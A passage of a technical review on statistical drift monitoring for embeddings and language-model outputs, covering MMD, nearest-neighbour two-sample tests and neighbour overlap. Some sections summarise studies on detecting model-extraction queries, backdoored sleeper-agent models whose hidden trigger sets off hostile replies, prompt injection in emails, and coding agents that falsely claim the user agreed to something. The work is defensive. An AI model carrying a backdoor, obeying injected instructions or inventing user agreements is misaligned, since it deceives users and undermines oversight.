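| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance detects more windows than MMD when 5% of the queries are extraction queries, but it also raises nearly 50 times as many false alarms. None of the six methods compared with MMD is a cosine distance between centroids, so the study doesn't show how much a company would gain by replacing that kind of monitor with MMD.

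The false alarm rate of 0.3% is well below the 5% that a 95th-percentile threshold would suggest, probably because the score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

The detector worked much better with larger windows. In a separate test on five of the combinations, it caught 74.4% of windows with 5% extraction queries when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. At 300 messages a day, our shop would need five days to fill the larger window.

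The method also depends on a clean reference sample. When Liu and colleagues mixed 1% extraction queries into the trusted traffic, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 10%, the detector raised alarms on 93.9% of clean windows and on none of the windows with 10% extraction queries, because those windows now matched the reference.

The test design probably overstates the detector's performance in two ways. The ordinary and extraction queries often come from different text collections, so the detector may partly be detecting the source of the text. The ordinary windows are random samples from a fixed collection, so they lack the seasonal changes and product launches that would probably raise the false alarm rate on a real service. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary traffic can drift until the reference sample is out of date.

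### Replies from a backdoored model

Some monitors score the model's replies instead of the incoming messages. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* to detect a backdoored model, which behaves normally until a hidden trigger in the prompt sets off bad behaviour. They flagged replies that were unusually far from the centroid of safe replies.

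In addition to measuring cosine distance, the monitor sends the model simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and compares the replies with earlier ones. It flags a reply if either check fails.

| Method | Triggered replies detected | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance to the average safe reply | 70% | 0% |
| Questions with known answers | 75% | 0% |
| Both | 85% | 0% |

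The test used only 40 replies, 20 safe and 20 triggered, all from one model responding to five prompts. A monitor that wrongly flags 14% of safe replies would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best results and don't mention testing them on separate replies.

The task was also unusually easy, because every triggered reply contained the same hostile phrase and no safe reply did. A simple text search would have found all 20 without a false alarm. A backdoor that inserts a subtle error into otherwise normal code would probably change the embedding much less.

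Some of the figures also contradict each other. The average distance was 0.11 for safe replies and 0.57 for triggered ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.11. The cut-off of 0.23 should therefore catch nearly all the triggered replies, but the reported detection rate is 70%. The printed counts for the combined method add up to 17 safe and 23 triggered replies instead of 20 of each.

### Emails compared with clean copies

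Prompt injection is text placed in an email or document to give a language model unauthorised instructions. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for it by measuring the cosine distance between an email and a clean version of the same email. A large distance suggests that the original contains something the clean version lacks.

Their test is much larger, with 51,603 pairs of texts. Half of the pairs included one text with an injection, and the rest were clean. With the best of four encoders, the detector classified 95.6% of the pairs correctly and found 94.5% of the injections.

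However, the detector needs a clean version of every email. Sekar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write these from emails they already knew contained injections. A company that receives an unknown email has no clean version. It could ask a language model to produce one, but that would add cost and delay, and the result would depend on how well the model recognised the injection. In some of the published examples, the clean version still contains the unwanted request.

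Some of the distance could also come from differences in style introduced by the rewriting. A pair with an injection contains an original email and GPT-3.5's version of it, while both texts in a clean pair appear to be machine-written.

Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on roughly 12,000 pairs labelled as clean or injected, although the method is called "zero-shot", which normally means that it needs no training examples for the task. Fine-tuning pulls clean pairs close together and pushes injected pairs far apart, so the results provide little evidence about cosine distance in an ordinary encoder. They also set the detector to flag about half of all pairs, which is also the share of injections in the test.

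The reported false alarm rates don't match the other results. For the best encoder, the table gives 2.3%, but the encoder's precision and recall imply 3.3%. If one email in a thousand contained an injection, a monitor with a 3.3% false alarm rate would catch about 94 of the 100 injections in 100,000 emails and raise about 3,300 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

### Comparing prompts with written examples

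*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. Over a long session, these agents may forget the user's instructions or falsely claim that the user agreed to something. The monitor compares each of the user's prompts with short example sentences that describe either good working habits or known mistakes. The prompt's score is its average cosine similarity to the three closest good examples minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. A low score triggers a warning to the agent.

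Wang originally compared each prompt with the centroid of all the good examples and the centroid of all the bad ones. He rejected this because averaging 25 varied examples produces a generic vector that blurs the differences between them. The argument is plausible, but the change hardly affected the results. On 50 good and 50 bad prompts, the AUC rose from 0.7928 to 0.7935. The AUC is the share of good-bad pairs ranked correctly, so the improvement amounts to about two of the 2,500 pairs. The new method does have the advantage of showing which examples caused the warning.

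Other changes mattered more:

| Change to the monitor | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rewriting general maxims as concrete first-person sentences | 0.5056 | 0.7928 |
| Using the three closest examples instead of the centroid | 0.7928 | 0.7935 |
| Switching from a Chinese-focused encoder to a multilingual one | 0.7935 | 0.8352 |
| Adding ten bad examples based on errors in the test | 0.8352 | 0.9232 |

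A maxim such as "simplicity over cleverness" doesn't resemble anything a user would type, which probably explains the first jump. Our shop should likewise use realistic customer messages as its examples rather than descriptions of topics.

The final 0.9232 is inflated because Wang added examples based on the prompts the monitor had got wrong and then tested it on the same prompts. He acknowledges this. In the abstract, he reports an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but in the section about that test he says the results will come later. He also wrote the original test prompts and works for the company that develops the product.

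The monitor scores what the user types, so even a perfect AUC wouldn't show that it can detect misbehaviour by the agent. In another experiment, Wang gave six language models the same 20 risky prompts with and without the warning, and a seventh model graded their behaviour from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.830 without the warning and 0.840 with it, a difference indistinguishable from chance. Only one of the four kinds of behaviour, resistance to inventing past agreements, improved significantly.

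### When the answer stays the same

Even a monitor that measures movement perfectly may raise false alarms. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, investigated this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They shifted, cropped and rotated images or added text to them, and checked whether the models' answers and activations changed. The main results come from testing Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on about 14,000 images with multiple-choice questions.

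Shifting an image changed the answer in 6.2% of trials and moved the activation an average cosine distance of about 0.01 from the original. Adding meaningful text to the image moved the activation further, by an average of about 0.134, and changed the answer in 19.2% of trials. About 81% of answers therefore stayed the same despite the added text.

Wani and colleagues conclude that a model's activations can move a long way while its answer stays the same. The averages don't fully prove this because they include images whose answers changed. But those images could account for the entire average distance of 0.134 only if their own average were about 0.7, which seems unlikely.

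A bigger problem is that these distances come from open-ended questions, while the answers come from multiple-choice questions. The activations moved less when the prompt listed the possible answers, so the gap between stable answers and moving activations may be smaller than it appears from the two sets of figures.

Shifting the images turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one.

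If the paired distance on the shop's 200 fixed prompts rises after an update, the engineers should compare the old and new answers before they undo the update. They can't judge harm from the size of the distance alone, because in the padding experiment described earlier, the only harmful change moved the activations least. If the answers are the same and the provider reveals the model's probabilities, the engineers can also check the margin, which Wani and colleagues define as the gap in log probability between the chosen answer and the runner-up. A shrinking margin suggests that another small change could alter the answer.

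## How do nearest-neighbour tests detect a change in the distribution of embeddings?

A nearest-neighbour test pools the embeddings of messages from March and this week, then checks whether those from the same period lie next to each other more often than expected by chance. If nothing has changed and the samples are the same size, a March message's nearest neighbour comes from this week about as often as from March. If customers have started writing about new topics, this week's embeddings cluster where there are none from March. The test doesn't compute an average embedding, so it can detect changes that leave the averages unchanged.

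### From sorted numbers to neighbours

The method grew out of a test for ordinary numbers. In 1940, Wald and Wolfowitz sorted two samples together and counted the runs, which are unbroken stretches of values from one sample. If the March values are 1, 2 and 3 and the current ones are 7, 8 and 9, there are two runs, whereas alternating values would give six. A small number of runs suggests that the samples differ.

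Embeddings with 768 entries have no natural order, so they can't be sorted. Chen and Friedman (2013), in *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, describe how Friedman and Rafsky got around this in 1979. They joined the vectors from both samples in a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects every vector with the smallest total length of links. They then counted the links between the two samples, and a small count suggested a difference. Adding a second and third tree, made of links not used in the earlier trees, usually made the test more powerful.

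Schilling in 1986 and Henze in 1988 used nearest neighbours instead of the spanning tree from earlier work. They pooled the two samples, linked each vector to its *k* closest vectors, and counted the links between vectors from the same sample. With 100 vectors in each sample and *k* = 1, there are 200 links, and without drift about 99.5 of them on average connect vectors from the same sample.

### Counting only the March side

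Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, use half of Henze's count. They look only at the reference vectors and count how many of their neighbours are also reference vectors:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{r=1}^{k}A\big(N_r(\mathbf r_i)\big)$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of reference vectors, *N*ᵣ(**r**ᵢ) is the *r*-th nearest neighbour of **r**ᵢ in the pool, and *A* is 1 if that neighbour is a reference vector and 0 if it is a current one.

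The expected count without drift is easy to work out. Let *n*₂ be the number of current vectors and *n* the total. Each reference vector has *n* − 1 possible neighbours, of which *n*₁ − 1 are reference vectors. If the labels have nothing to do with the positions, each neighbour has a chance of (*n*₁ − 1)/(*n* − 1) of being a reference vector. There are *k* neighbours for each of the *n*₁ reference vectors, so

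$$E[T]=k\,\frac{n_1(n_1-1)}{n-1}$$

With 100 vectors a side and *k* = 1, the expected count is 49.7, slightly below 50 because a vector can't be its own neighbour. In the earlier example, gift cards and garden furniture replace refunds and deliveries. If we add a little random variation so that no two messages coincide, every March message's nearest neighbour is another March message on the same topic, so the count is 100. Chance would move the count by only about 5 either way, so the test easily detects the change, which centroid distance and mean pairwise distance both missed.

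ASK-NN also detects the loss of a topic. If everybody asks about refunds this week, the 50 March messages about deliveries have only each other as neighbours and contribute 50 to the count. The 50 March messages about refunds share their region with 100 current ones, so each has 149 possible neighbours, 49 of them from March, and together they add about 16.4. The total is 66.4, roughly three standard deviations above the expected count.

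A small new topic is still hard to detect. With 1,000 messages in each sample, a new topic that makes up 2% of this week's messages raises the expected count from 499.7 to 504.8, but the count varies by about 17 by chance. A new topic that makes up 10% of the messages raises the expected count by only 26.

The expected count depends on the sample sizes and *k* but not on the encoder. The test uses only the order of the distances, so it doesn't matter that an encoder like GPT-2 squeezes them all into a narrow range. But the count doesn't measure how far the messages have moved. If the shop's app adds a footer that shifts every vector by more than the usual distance between neighbours, the count goes to 100, just as it does when all the topics change.

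### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the extraction detector in the previous section used, can detect the same kinds of change without finding any neighbours. It needs a kernel, a function κ that gives the similarity of two vectors, and it compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{\kappa(\mathbf r,\mathbf r')}+\overline{\kappa(\mathbf c,\mathbf c')}-2\,\overline{\kappa(\mathbf r,\mathbf c)}$$

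The bars denote averages over all pairs, as before. With a cosine kernel, MMD² equals the corrected pairwise score from earlier, so it compares only the average unit vectors and is 0 whenever they are equal.

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$\kappa(\mathbf x,\mathbf y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf x-\mathbf y\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

This similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between vectors grows. The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly it falls, and a common choice is the median distance in the pool. According to *Distribution Shift*, in the documentation for the dataset-evaluation library DataEval, MMD with this kernel can detect any difference between two distributions.

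In the four-topic example, the median distance is 0.707, and this is used as the bandwidth. Within a period, two messages have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0.368 if they don't, which averages to 0.684. A March message and a current one have a similarity of 0.607, so MMD² is 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.155, large enough to show the change. With a bandwidth ten times larger, MMD² would be only about 0.00002, because a very wide kernel gives every pair of vectors a similarity close to 1 and the result again depends almost entirely on the average vectors.

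### Shifted averages and wider spread

To compare the tests, Zakharov and colleagues drew two samples of 250 vectors from normal distributions, with 2 to 2,500 entries per vector. In one set of trials they shifted the average of the second sample, and in the other they increased its standard deviation up to tenfold. They set every test to a false alarm rate of 5%.

MMD and Hotelling's test detected shifts in the average most often. Hotelling's test is well suited to this task because it compares the averages directly, after adjusting for how the entries vary together. ASK-NN detected the larger shifts but didn't outperform the other tests. When the spread increased, ASK-NN did best across the whole range of dimensions, with MMD close behind. Henze's count detected almost none of the changes in spread.

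Typical distances explain this failure. Suppose the March vectors have *d* entries, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and this week's entries have standard deviation σ. The average squared distances are

$$\underbrace{2d}_{\text{March to March}}\qquad \underbrace{(1+\sigma^2)d}_{\text{March to current}}\qquad \underbrace{2\sigma^2 d}_{\text{current to current}}$$

Suppose each vector has 100 entries, and their standard deviation rises from 1 in March to 1.1 this week while their means stay the same. The expected squared distance is then 200 between two March vectors, 221 between a March vector and a current one, and 242 between two current vectors. The March sample forms an inner layer and this week's sample an outer one, so both March and current vectors tend to be closer to March vectors. Nearest-neighbour links within the March sample therefore increase, those within this week's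 sample decrease, and Henze's total count of same-sample links hardly changes.

Chen and Friedman give an example with two samples of 1,000 vectors, each vector having 100 entries. They made the second sample's standard deviation 10% larger and shifted its mean by a distance of 1. In a typical run, the minimum spanning tree had 979 links between the samples, close to the 1,000 expected without drift. Of the other links, 991 were within the first sample and only 29 within the second, where about 500 were expected for each. ASK-NN succeeds on such data because it counts only the March side, so a shortfall in this week's sample can't cancel out an excess in March's.

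More data would eventually help Henze's count, because vectors in a dense enough outer layer would have close neighbours within that layer. But Chen and Friedman estimate that this would take about 10¹⁰ vectors in 30 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 65.

They propose keeping both counts. When the samples are the same size, their statistic is

$$S=Z_{\text{sum}}^2+Z_{\text{diff}}^2$$

where *Z*-sum is the number of standard deviations by which the sum of the two counts differs from its expected value, and *Z*-diff is the same for their difference. If both samples gain links, the sum is large. If one gains and the other loses, the difference is large.

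Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, simulated this statistic with 100 vectors a side, 100 entries per vector and *k* = 1:

| Change | Average *Z*-sum | Average *Z*-diff | How often the test raised an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | | 4.9% |
| Average moves by a distance of 2 | 2.65 | 0.03 | 65.6% |
| Standard deviation rises by 8% | 0.23 | 3.86 | 96.7% |

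*Z*-sum is equivalent to Henze's count here, so Henze's test would have been unlikely to detect the wider spread. When only the average shifts, Henze's test is slightly more powerful than *S*, as Chen and Friedman found in their simulations.

A similar cancellation can occur in MMD. In *Cursive* (Chen, 2026), the increase in spread shrinks as the dimension grows, from 10% at 100 dimensions to 0.6% at 30,000. With 100 vectors in each sample, *S* detected it almost every time, while MMD's power fell substantially. MMD did well in the ASK-NN trials probably because many of the increases there were much larger. Most of the evidence for keeping both counts comes from Chen and co-authors, and it is mainly from simulated data rather than text embeddings.

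### When the messages bunch up

ASK-NN raises an alarm only if the count is unusually high. This could be a problem when the current messages become less varied, as in the earlier example of the failed delivery run. Zakharov and colleagues tested only increases in spread, so they provide no direct evidence about this case.

ASK-NN would probably miss many such changes. Chen points out that multiplying every vector by the same number leaves the neighbours unchanged, so shrinking this week's sample has the same effect on the links as enlarging the March sample. March becomes the outer layer, and its count falls. If the roles in Chen and Friedman's example were reversed, March would have 29 links instead of 991, far below the 500 expected, and a test that flags only high counts would miss the change.

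The same can happen with vectors of length 1. Suppose the mean cosine distance is 0.4 within March and 0.2 within this week, and the two average vectors point the same way. The identity from Chang and colleagues then gives a mean distance of 1 − √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.31, between the periods. March messages are therefore closer, on average, to this week's messages than to each other.

Zakharov and colleagues do prove that their test detects any change if the samples are large enough. As they grow, the share of all links that run from March to March approaches

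$$\int\frac{\tau^2f(x)^2}{\tau f(x)+(1-\tau)g(x)}\,dx\;\ge\;\tau^2$$

where *f* and *g* are the densities of the March and current vectors and τ is March's share of the pool. The two sides are equal only if the distributions are the same, so with enough data the count rises even when the messages bunch up. But the proof keeps the dimension fixed while the samples grow, and in hundreds of dimensions "enough" may be as unattainable as the 10²⁰ vectors above.

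Nearest-neighbour tests could work better on real messages than in these simulations. A March question about an invoice probably has another invoice question as its nearest neighbour, even if this week's messages have gathered near the overall average. The number of March messages that would change neighbours depends on how tightly the topics cluster, and nobody appears to have measured this for ASK-NN on text.

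The shop can protect itself by also raising an alarm when the count is unusually low, or by using *S*. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* describes a similar solution by Mondal and colleagues, who subtract the expected share of within-sample neighbours from the observed share for each sample, then square the differences or take their absolute values so that they can't cancel out. In *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (2025), Kanekar also proposes a two-sided test and finds that it removes a weakness of the one-sided version. Researchers have tried changing the distance measure instead, as in *On high-dimensional modifications of some graph-based two-sample tests* (2018).

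### Machine-written texts and hallucinations

Zakharov and colleagues also tested ASK-NN on real text, comparing scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. The abstracts came from RAID, a collection for evaluating detectors of machine-written text, and were embedded with a multilingual encoder. Most of the tests, including ASK-NN, rarely missed the difference once the samples were moderately large. This is easier than most monitoring because every text in the second sample came from GPT-4, whereas a shop would want to detect a change in a small part of its messages.

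Their other application is detecting hallucinations, meaning replies that the supplied source text doesn't support. They treat the activations of the prompt's tokens as the reference sample and those of the reply's tokens as the current sample. A high count means the reply's activations lie apart from the prompt's, which they take as a sign of hallucination. The table shows the AUC for telling hallucinated replies from supported ones.

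| Task | Model | ASK-NN | Henze's count | MMD |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long answers (MS MARCO) | Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| News summaries | Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Long answers (MS MARCO) | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| News summaries | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

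ASK-NN and Henze's count never differ by more than 0.03, which is within the reported margins of error. Counting only one side therefore made no clear difference here, unlike in the simulations. For news summaries, LLaMA-2's scores are barely better than chance. Both models date from 2023, so the results may not carry over to current models.

Anyone who uses this method also needs to allow for length, because the expected count depends on the number of tokens in the prompt and in the reply. A raw count of 300 can be high for one pair and low for another.

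### Scoring single messages

A neighbour count describes a whole sample. To score one message **x**, the engineers can measure its distance to the *k*-th nearest March vector:

$$s_k(\mathbf x)=d\big(\mathbf x,\mathbf r_{(k)}\big)$$

where **r** with the index (*k*) is the *k*-th closest March vector to **x**. With *k* = 1, this is the closest-example score from earlier, with the whole March sample as the examples. A larger *k* protects against flukes. If one March customer typed gibberish, a new gibberish message would have a close nearest neighbour but a distant tenth one.

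DataEval scores each new vector by its average distance to the *k* nearest reference vectors, with *k* = 10 by default. For a baseline, it scores each reference vector the same way, leaving out the vector itself. It can flag a single item whose score exceeds a high percentile of the baseline scores. For a whole batch, it uses a rank test to check whether the new scores tend to be larger than the baseline scores. Because the test detects only increases in distance, it misses the same change that ASK-NN misses, where new messages cluster in a region that already contained many March messages.

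In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested neighbour distances on language models that choose among fixed options, for example to route customer requests. They averaged the final-layer activations over each input and measured the distance from this average to those of ordinary inputs. Each simulated stream contained 200 ordinary inputs followed by 200 inputs, some or all of which came from a changed source. An alarm went off when a running total of the distances grew too large.

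When all the later inputs came from a new field, such as banking questions or financial tweets, the monitor detected 97% of the changes with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 98% with a 4-billion-parameter one. It also detected the change in 98% of the streams where half the later requests fitted none of the offered options. In both cases, the alarm came within about 12 inputs on average. The false alarm rate was 5% to 6%.

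But when only the frequencies of familiar news categories changed, the monitor detected between 0% and 1% of the changes. Each article still resembled earlier ones, so its neighbours were as close as before. A test of how often the model chose each category detected 95% to 99% of these changes when they affected all the later inputs. The distances were also poor predictors of whether the model's answers were right. On their own, they ranked wrong answers above correct ones with an AUC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one.

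The next table shows the results of the three methods on the earlier examples, with 100 messages in each sample and *k* = 1. The last column gives the number of current messages that are unusually far from every March message.

| Change | ASK-NN's count | Henze's count | Distant messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49.7 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Two new topics replace two old ones | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| One of two topics disappears | 66.4 | 132.9 | 0 |
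| Two of the 100 messages are about a new topic | 50.3 | 100.5 | 2 |
| Two customer groups exchange topics | 49.7 | 99.5 | 0 |

The neighbour counts detect a missing topic, and the single-message distances detect a small new one, so it makes sense to run both. Detecting the swap between customer groups still requires a separate test for each group.

### How many neighbours?

Researchers have not agreed on a rule for choosing *k*. Mondal and colleagues used *k* = 3 throughout and left the question open. Kanekar shows mathematically that power grows when *k* increases with the sample size, which agrees with Friedman and Rafsky's finding that extra trees help.

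A very large *k*, however, works poorly for rare topics. Suppose only ten March messages were about gift wrapping. With *k* = 50, at least 41 of each one's neighbours are about something else, so the count barely changes if customers stop asking about gift wrapping. The single-message distance would also be large for an ordinary gift-wrapping question, because its 50th neighbour is about another topic. A value between 3 and 10 seems a reasonable start. The engineers can test it by adding known messages to a trusted sample and checking how many it takes to raise an alarm.

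### Hubs

In high dimensions, some vectors become hubs, meaning they are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Chen's analysis of normal data helps explain this by showing that a vector's nearest neighbour tends to lie closer to the overall average than a typical vector does. The same central vectors are therefore chosen repeatedly.

Zhu and Chen (2023), in *A new robust graph for graph-based methods*, counted the links among 200 vectors when each was linked to its five nearest neighbours (*k* = 5). Each vector had five outgoing links and, on average, five incoming ones, for an average total of ten. The five best-connected vectors averaged 17 links in 5 dimensions and about 50 in 500 dimensions. A vector with 50 links is among the five nearest neighbours of 45 others, nearly a quarter of the pool.

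Hubs make neighbour counts unstable, because a single hub's label can affect dozens of links. When Zhu and Chen swapped the labels of the five biggest hubs, the power of *S* fell sharply. Swapping the labels of the five most outlying vectors reduced it only slightly, because few other vectors have an outlier as a neighbour.

The effect also appears in the variance of ASK-NN's count without drift:

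$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\frac{k\,n_1(n_1-1)\,n_2}{(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}\left[(n_1-2)\,c+(n_2-1)\left(1+v-\frac{2k}{n-1}\right)\right]$$

Here *v* is the share of links that run in both directions, and *c* is the variance of the number of incoming links per vector, divided by *k*, which measures how unevenly those links are distributed. With 100 vectors in each sample and *k* = 1, *c* = 0.7 and *v* = 0.6 give a standard deviation of 5.4. If hubs raise *c* to 5 and *v* falls to 0.2, the standard deviation rises to 8.8, and the test needs a larger change to raise an alarm.

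Zhu and Chen build the links with a penalty on the squared number of links at each vector, so that some vectors are linked to a slightly more distant neighbour instead of a hub. This reduced the average number of links at the five biggest hubs from about 50 to 22 in 500 dimensions. It generally improved detection of changes in spread but made little difference for shifted averages. *A Robust Framework for Graph-based Two-Sample Tests Using Weights* (2023) keeps the hubs but gives their links less weight. The shop can first check whether hubs are a problem by counting how often each message appears as a neighbour. Real embeddings may form fewer hubs than simulated vectors with the same number of dimensions, because their entries are not independent.

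### Computing cost

ASK-NN compares every March vector with the whole pool, which takes time proportional to *n*₁ × *n* × *d*, where *d* is the number of entries per vector. MMD and Henze's count take time proportional to *n*² × *d*. ASK-NN is much faster only if the reference sample is much smaller than the current one. Our shop has 10,000 March messages and 2,000 new ones, so ASK-NN makes only a sixth fewer comparisons.

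Storing old results saves much more computation, because the distances among the March messages never change. The engineers can record each March message's distance to its nearest March neighbours once, then compute only the 20 million distances between March and current messages each week. With *k* = 1, a March message counts if its stored distance is smaller than its distance to every new message. The test still takes far more computation than the single dot product for mean pairwise distance, and the shop has to keep all its March vectors.

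Zakharov and colleagues timed the tests on up to 32,768 vectors, using an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. ASK-NN ran slightly faster than Henze's count, and its running time grew much more slowly than MMD's. MMD also ran out of memory at smaller sample sizes.

### Shuffling the labels

Zakharov and colleagues first set ASK-NN's threshold with a formula that treats the count as normally distributed. On the abstracts, the resulting false alarm rate could differ from the intended 5%. They therefore switched to the permutation test from the first section, which kept the rate close to 5%, and ASK-NN remained powerful.

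Shuffling takes little computation because the vectors stay in place, so the engineers find the neighbours once and only recount the labels after each shuffle. If the samples differ in size, the engineers can keep those sizes when they shuffle, but Henze's count may still lose power. *A weighted edge-count two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (2016) presents a weighted version of the spanning-tree count for this case.

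Shuffling gives the right false alarm rate only if any message could equally well have come from either period. This condition fails when messages depend on each other. If one customer sends five versions of the same complaint this week, the versions are each other's nearest neighbours and look like drift even if customers in general haven't changed. The engineers can keep one message per customer or keep each customer's messages together when shuffling. The tokens of one text depend on each other even more strongly, so in the hallucination tests the count works as a score but doesn't give a reliable p-value. Zakharov and colleagues suggest shuffling whole blocks of tokens.

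Identical messages can also make the count too high when there is no drift. Hundreds of customers may write "Where is my order?", and their vectors are all at distance 0 from each other. If the software breaks ties by position in the file and the March messages come first, it will pick March neighbours too often. Breaking ties at random avoids this. The engineers can check the procedure by splitting the March messages into two random halves a few hundred times and confirming that about 5% of the splits raise an alarm. They can then deal with the extra false alarms that come from testing every week.

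## How can nearest neighbours show that the model itself has changed?

When the shop's encoder gets an update, the engineers can run their 200 fixed prompts through the old and new versions and compare each prompt's nearest neighbours. If "Where is my refund?" used to lie next to other refund questions but now lies next to gift card questions, searches that use the encoder will probably return different results.

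### Counting the neighbours that stay

Neighbour overlap is the average share of a prompt's *k* nearest neighbours that stay the same:

$$O_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big|N^{\text{old}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{new}}_k(i)\big|}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of prompts, and *N*ₖ is the set of the *k* other prompts nearest to prompt *i* in one version of the model. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same formula to compare two layers of one network.

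The Jaccard form divides by the number of different prompts on the two lists together:

$$J_k(i)=\frac{\big|N^{\text{old}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{new}}_k(i)\big|}{\big|N^{\text{old}}_k(i)\cup N^{\text{new}}_k(i)\big|}$$

Suppose *k* = 2, and a prompt's neighbours were A and B before the update and are A and C after it. One of the two neighbours stayed, so the overlap is 1/2. Together the lists contain three different prompts, so the Jaccard score is 1/3. For a single prompt with Jaccard score *J*, the overlap is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so the two measures always rank prompts the same way. Cain's figure of 0.72, mentioned earlier, is a Jaccard score, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, not 28%.

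### Correcting for chance

Even two unrelated encoders would share some neighbours by chance. If the new arrangement were unrelated to the old one, each old neighbour would be equally likely to be any of the *n* − 1 other prompts. The new list contains *k* of these prompts, so each old neighbour would have a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being on it, which is also the expected overlap. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) and *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) both prove this. With the shop's 200 prompts and *k* = 10, chance overlap is 10/199, or about 0.05. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026), which compares embeddings of astronomical objects, has a chance level of only 0.0031 because it looks for ten neighbours among 3,277 objects.

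A simple correction rescales the overlap so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$O_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{O_k-c}{1-c},\qquad c=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

For the shop, the correction would lower an overlap of 0.60 to 0.58, so it hardly matters when *k* is small compared with *n*. With *k* = 100, chance overlap would be 0.50, and the correction would lower the same 0.60 to 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues instead correct for chance by randomly reassigning one model's vectors to different texts, recomputing the overlap, and repeating this many times. They set scores below a high quantile of the shuffled results to 0. This is more work than using the formula, but it also works when engineers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers, and the best of 576 chance results will usually be well above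 *k*/(*n* − 1). Repeating the whole search after each shuffle corrects for this.

For drift monitoring, though, the baseline should again be the overlap between two runs of the same version, which should be close to 1 for an encoder with fixed weights. Chance is the wrong baseline because an overlap of 0.30 would be six times the shop's chance level even though 70% of the neighbours had changed.

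The expected overlap can be much lower if the provider retrains the encoder from scratch. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier, 2026) cites work by Hellrich and Hahn, who trained word vectors repeatedly on the same text, changing only the random seed, and found that the nearest neighbours varied substantially. So an overlap of 0.7 after retraining might be no lower than a second training run on the old data would give.

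### Using the similarities as well as the lists

Neighbour overlap counts all replacements equally. If B's cosine with the prompt falls from 0.80 to 0.79 while C's rises from 0.79 to 0.80, C replaces B on the list and the overlap drops to 1/2, although each cosine changed by only 0.01.

Second-order similarity takes the size of such changes into account. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, take every item that is on either neighbour list and write down its cosine with the text in the old version, then do the same in the new version. This gives two short vectors of similarities. The second-order similarity is the cosine between them:

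$$S_2(i)=\cos\big(\mathbf s^{\text{old}}_i,\mathbf s^{\text{new}}_i\big),\qquad \mathbf s_i=\big(\cos(\mathbf x_i,\mathbf x_j)\big)_{\,j\in N^{\text{old}}_k(i)\,\cup\,N^{\text{new}}_k(i)}$$

In the near-tie, suppose A has a cosine of 0.9 in both versions. The vectors are then (0.9, 0.80, 0.79) and (0.9, 0.79, 0.80), and the distance between them is about 0.00005. If B had instead fallen from 0.8 to 0.3 and C had risen from 0.3 to 0.8, the vectors would be (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.8). The distance would be 0.16, but the overlap would still be 1/2.

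Second-order similarity works poorly for an encoder such as GPT-2, where nearly all cosines are close to 1. Both vectors then consist of numbers close to 1, so their distance is tiny whatever the update did. Centring the embeddings first helps, and overlap doesn't have this problem. Second-order similarity also needs more storage. The shop can compute overlap from just ten stored prompt numbers for each prompt, but second-order similarity requires the old cosines of prompts that become neighbours only later, so the shop has to keep the old vectors or all their pairwise cosines.

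### Why the two versions need no common coordinates

Unlike paired distance, neighbour measures work even if the two versions don't share a coordinate system. The engineers find a prompt's neighbours separately among the old vectors and among the new ones, then compare the two lists of prompts. Rotating all the vectors changes neither list. The shop can even compare an encoder that outputs 768 numbers with one that outputs 3,072.

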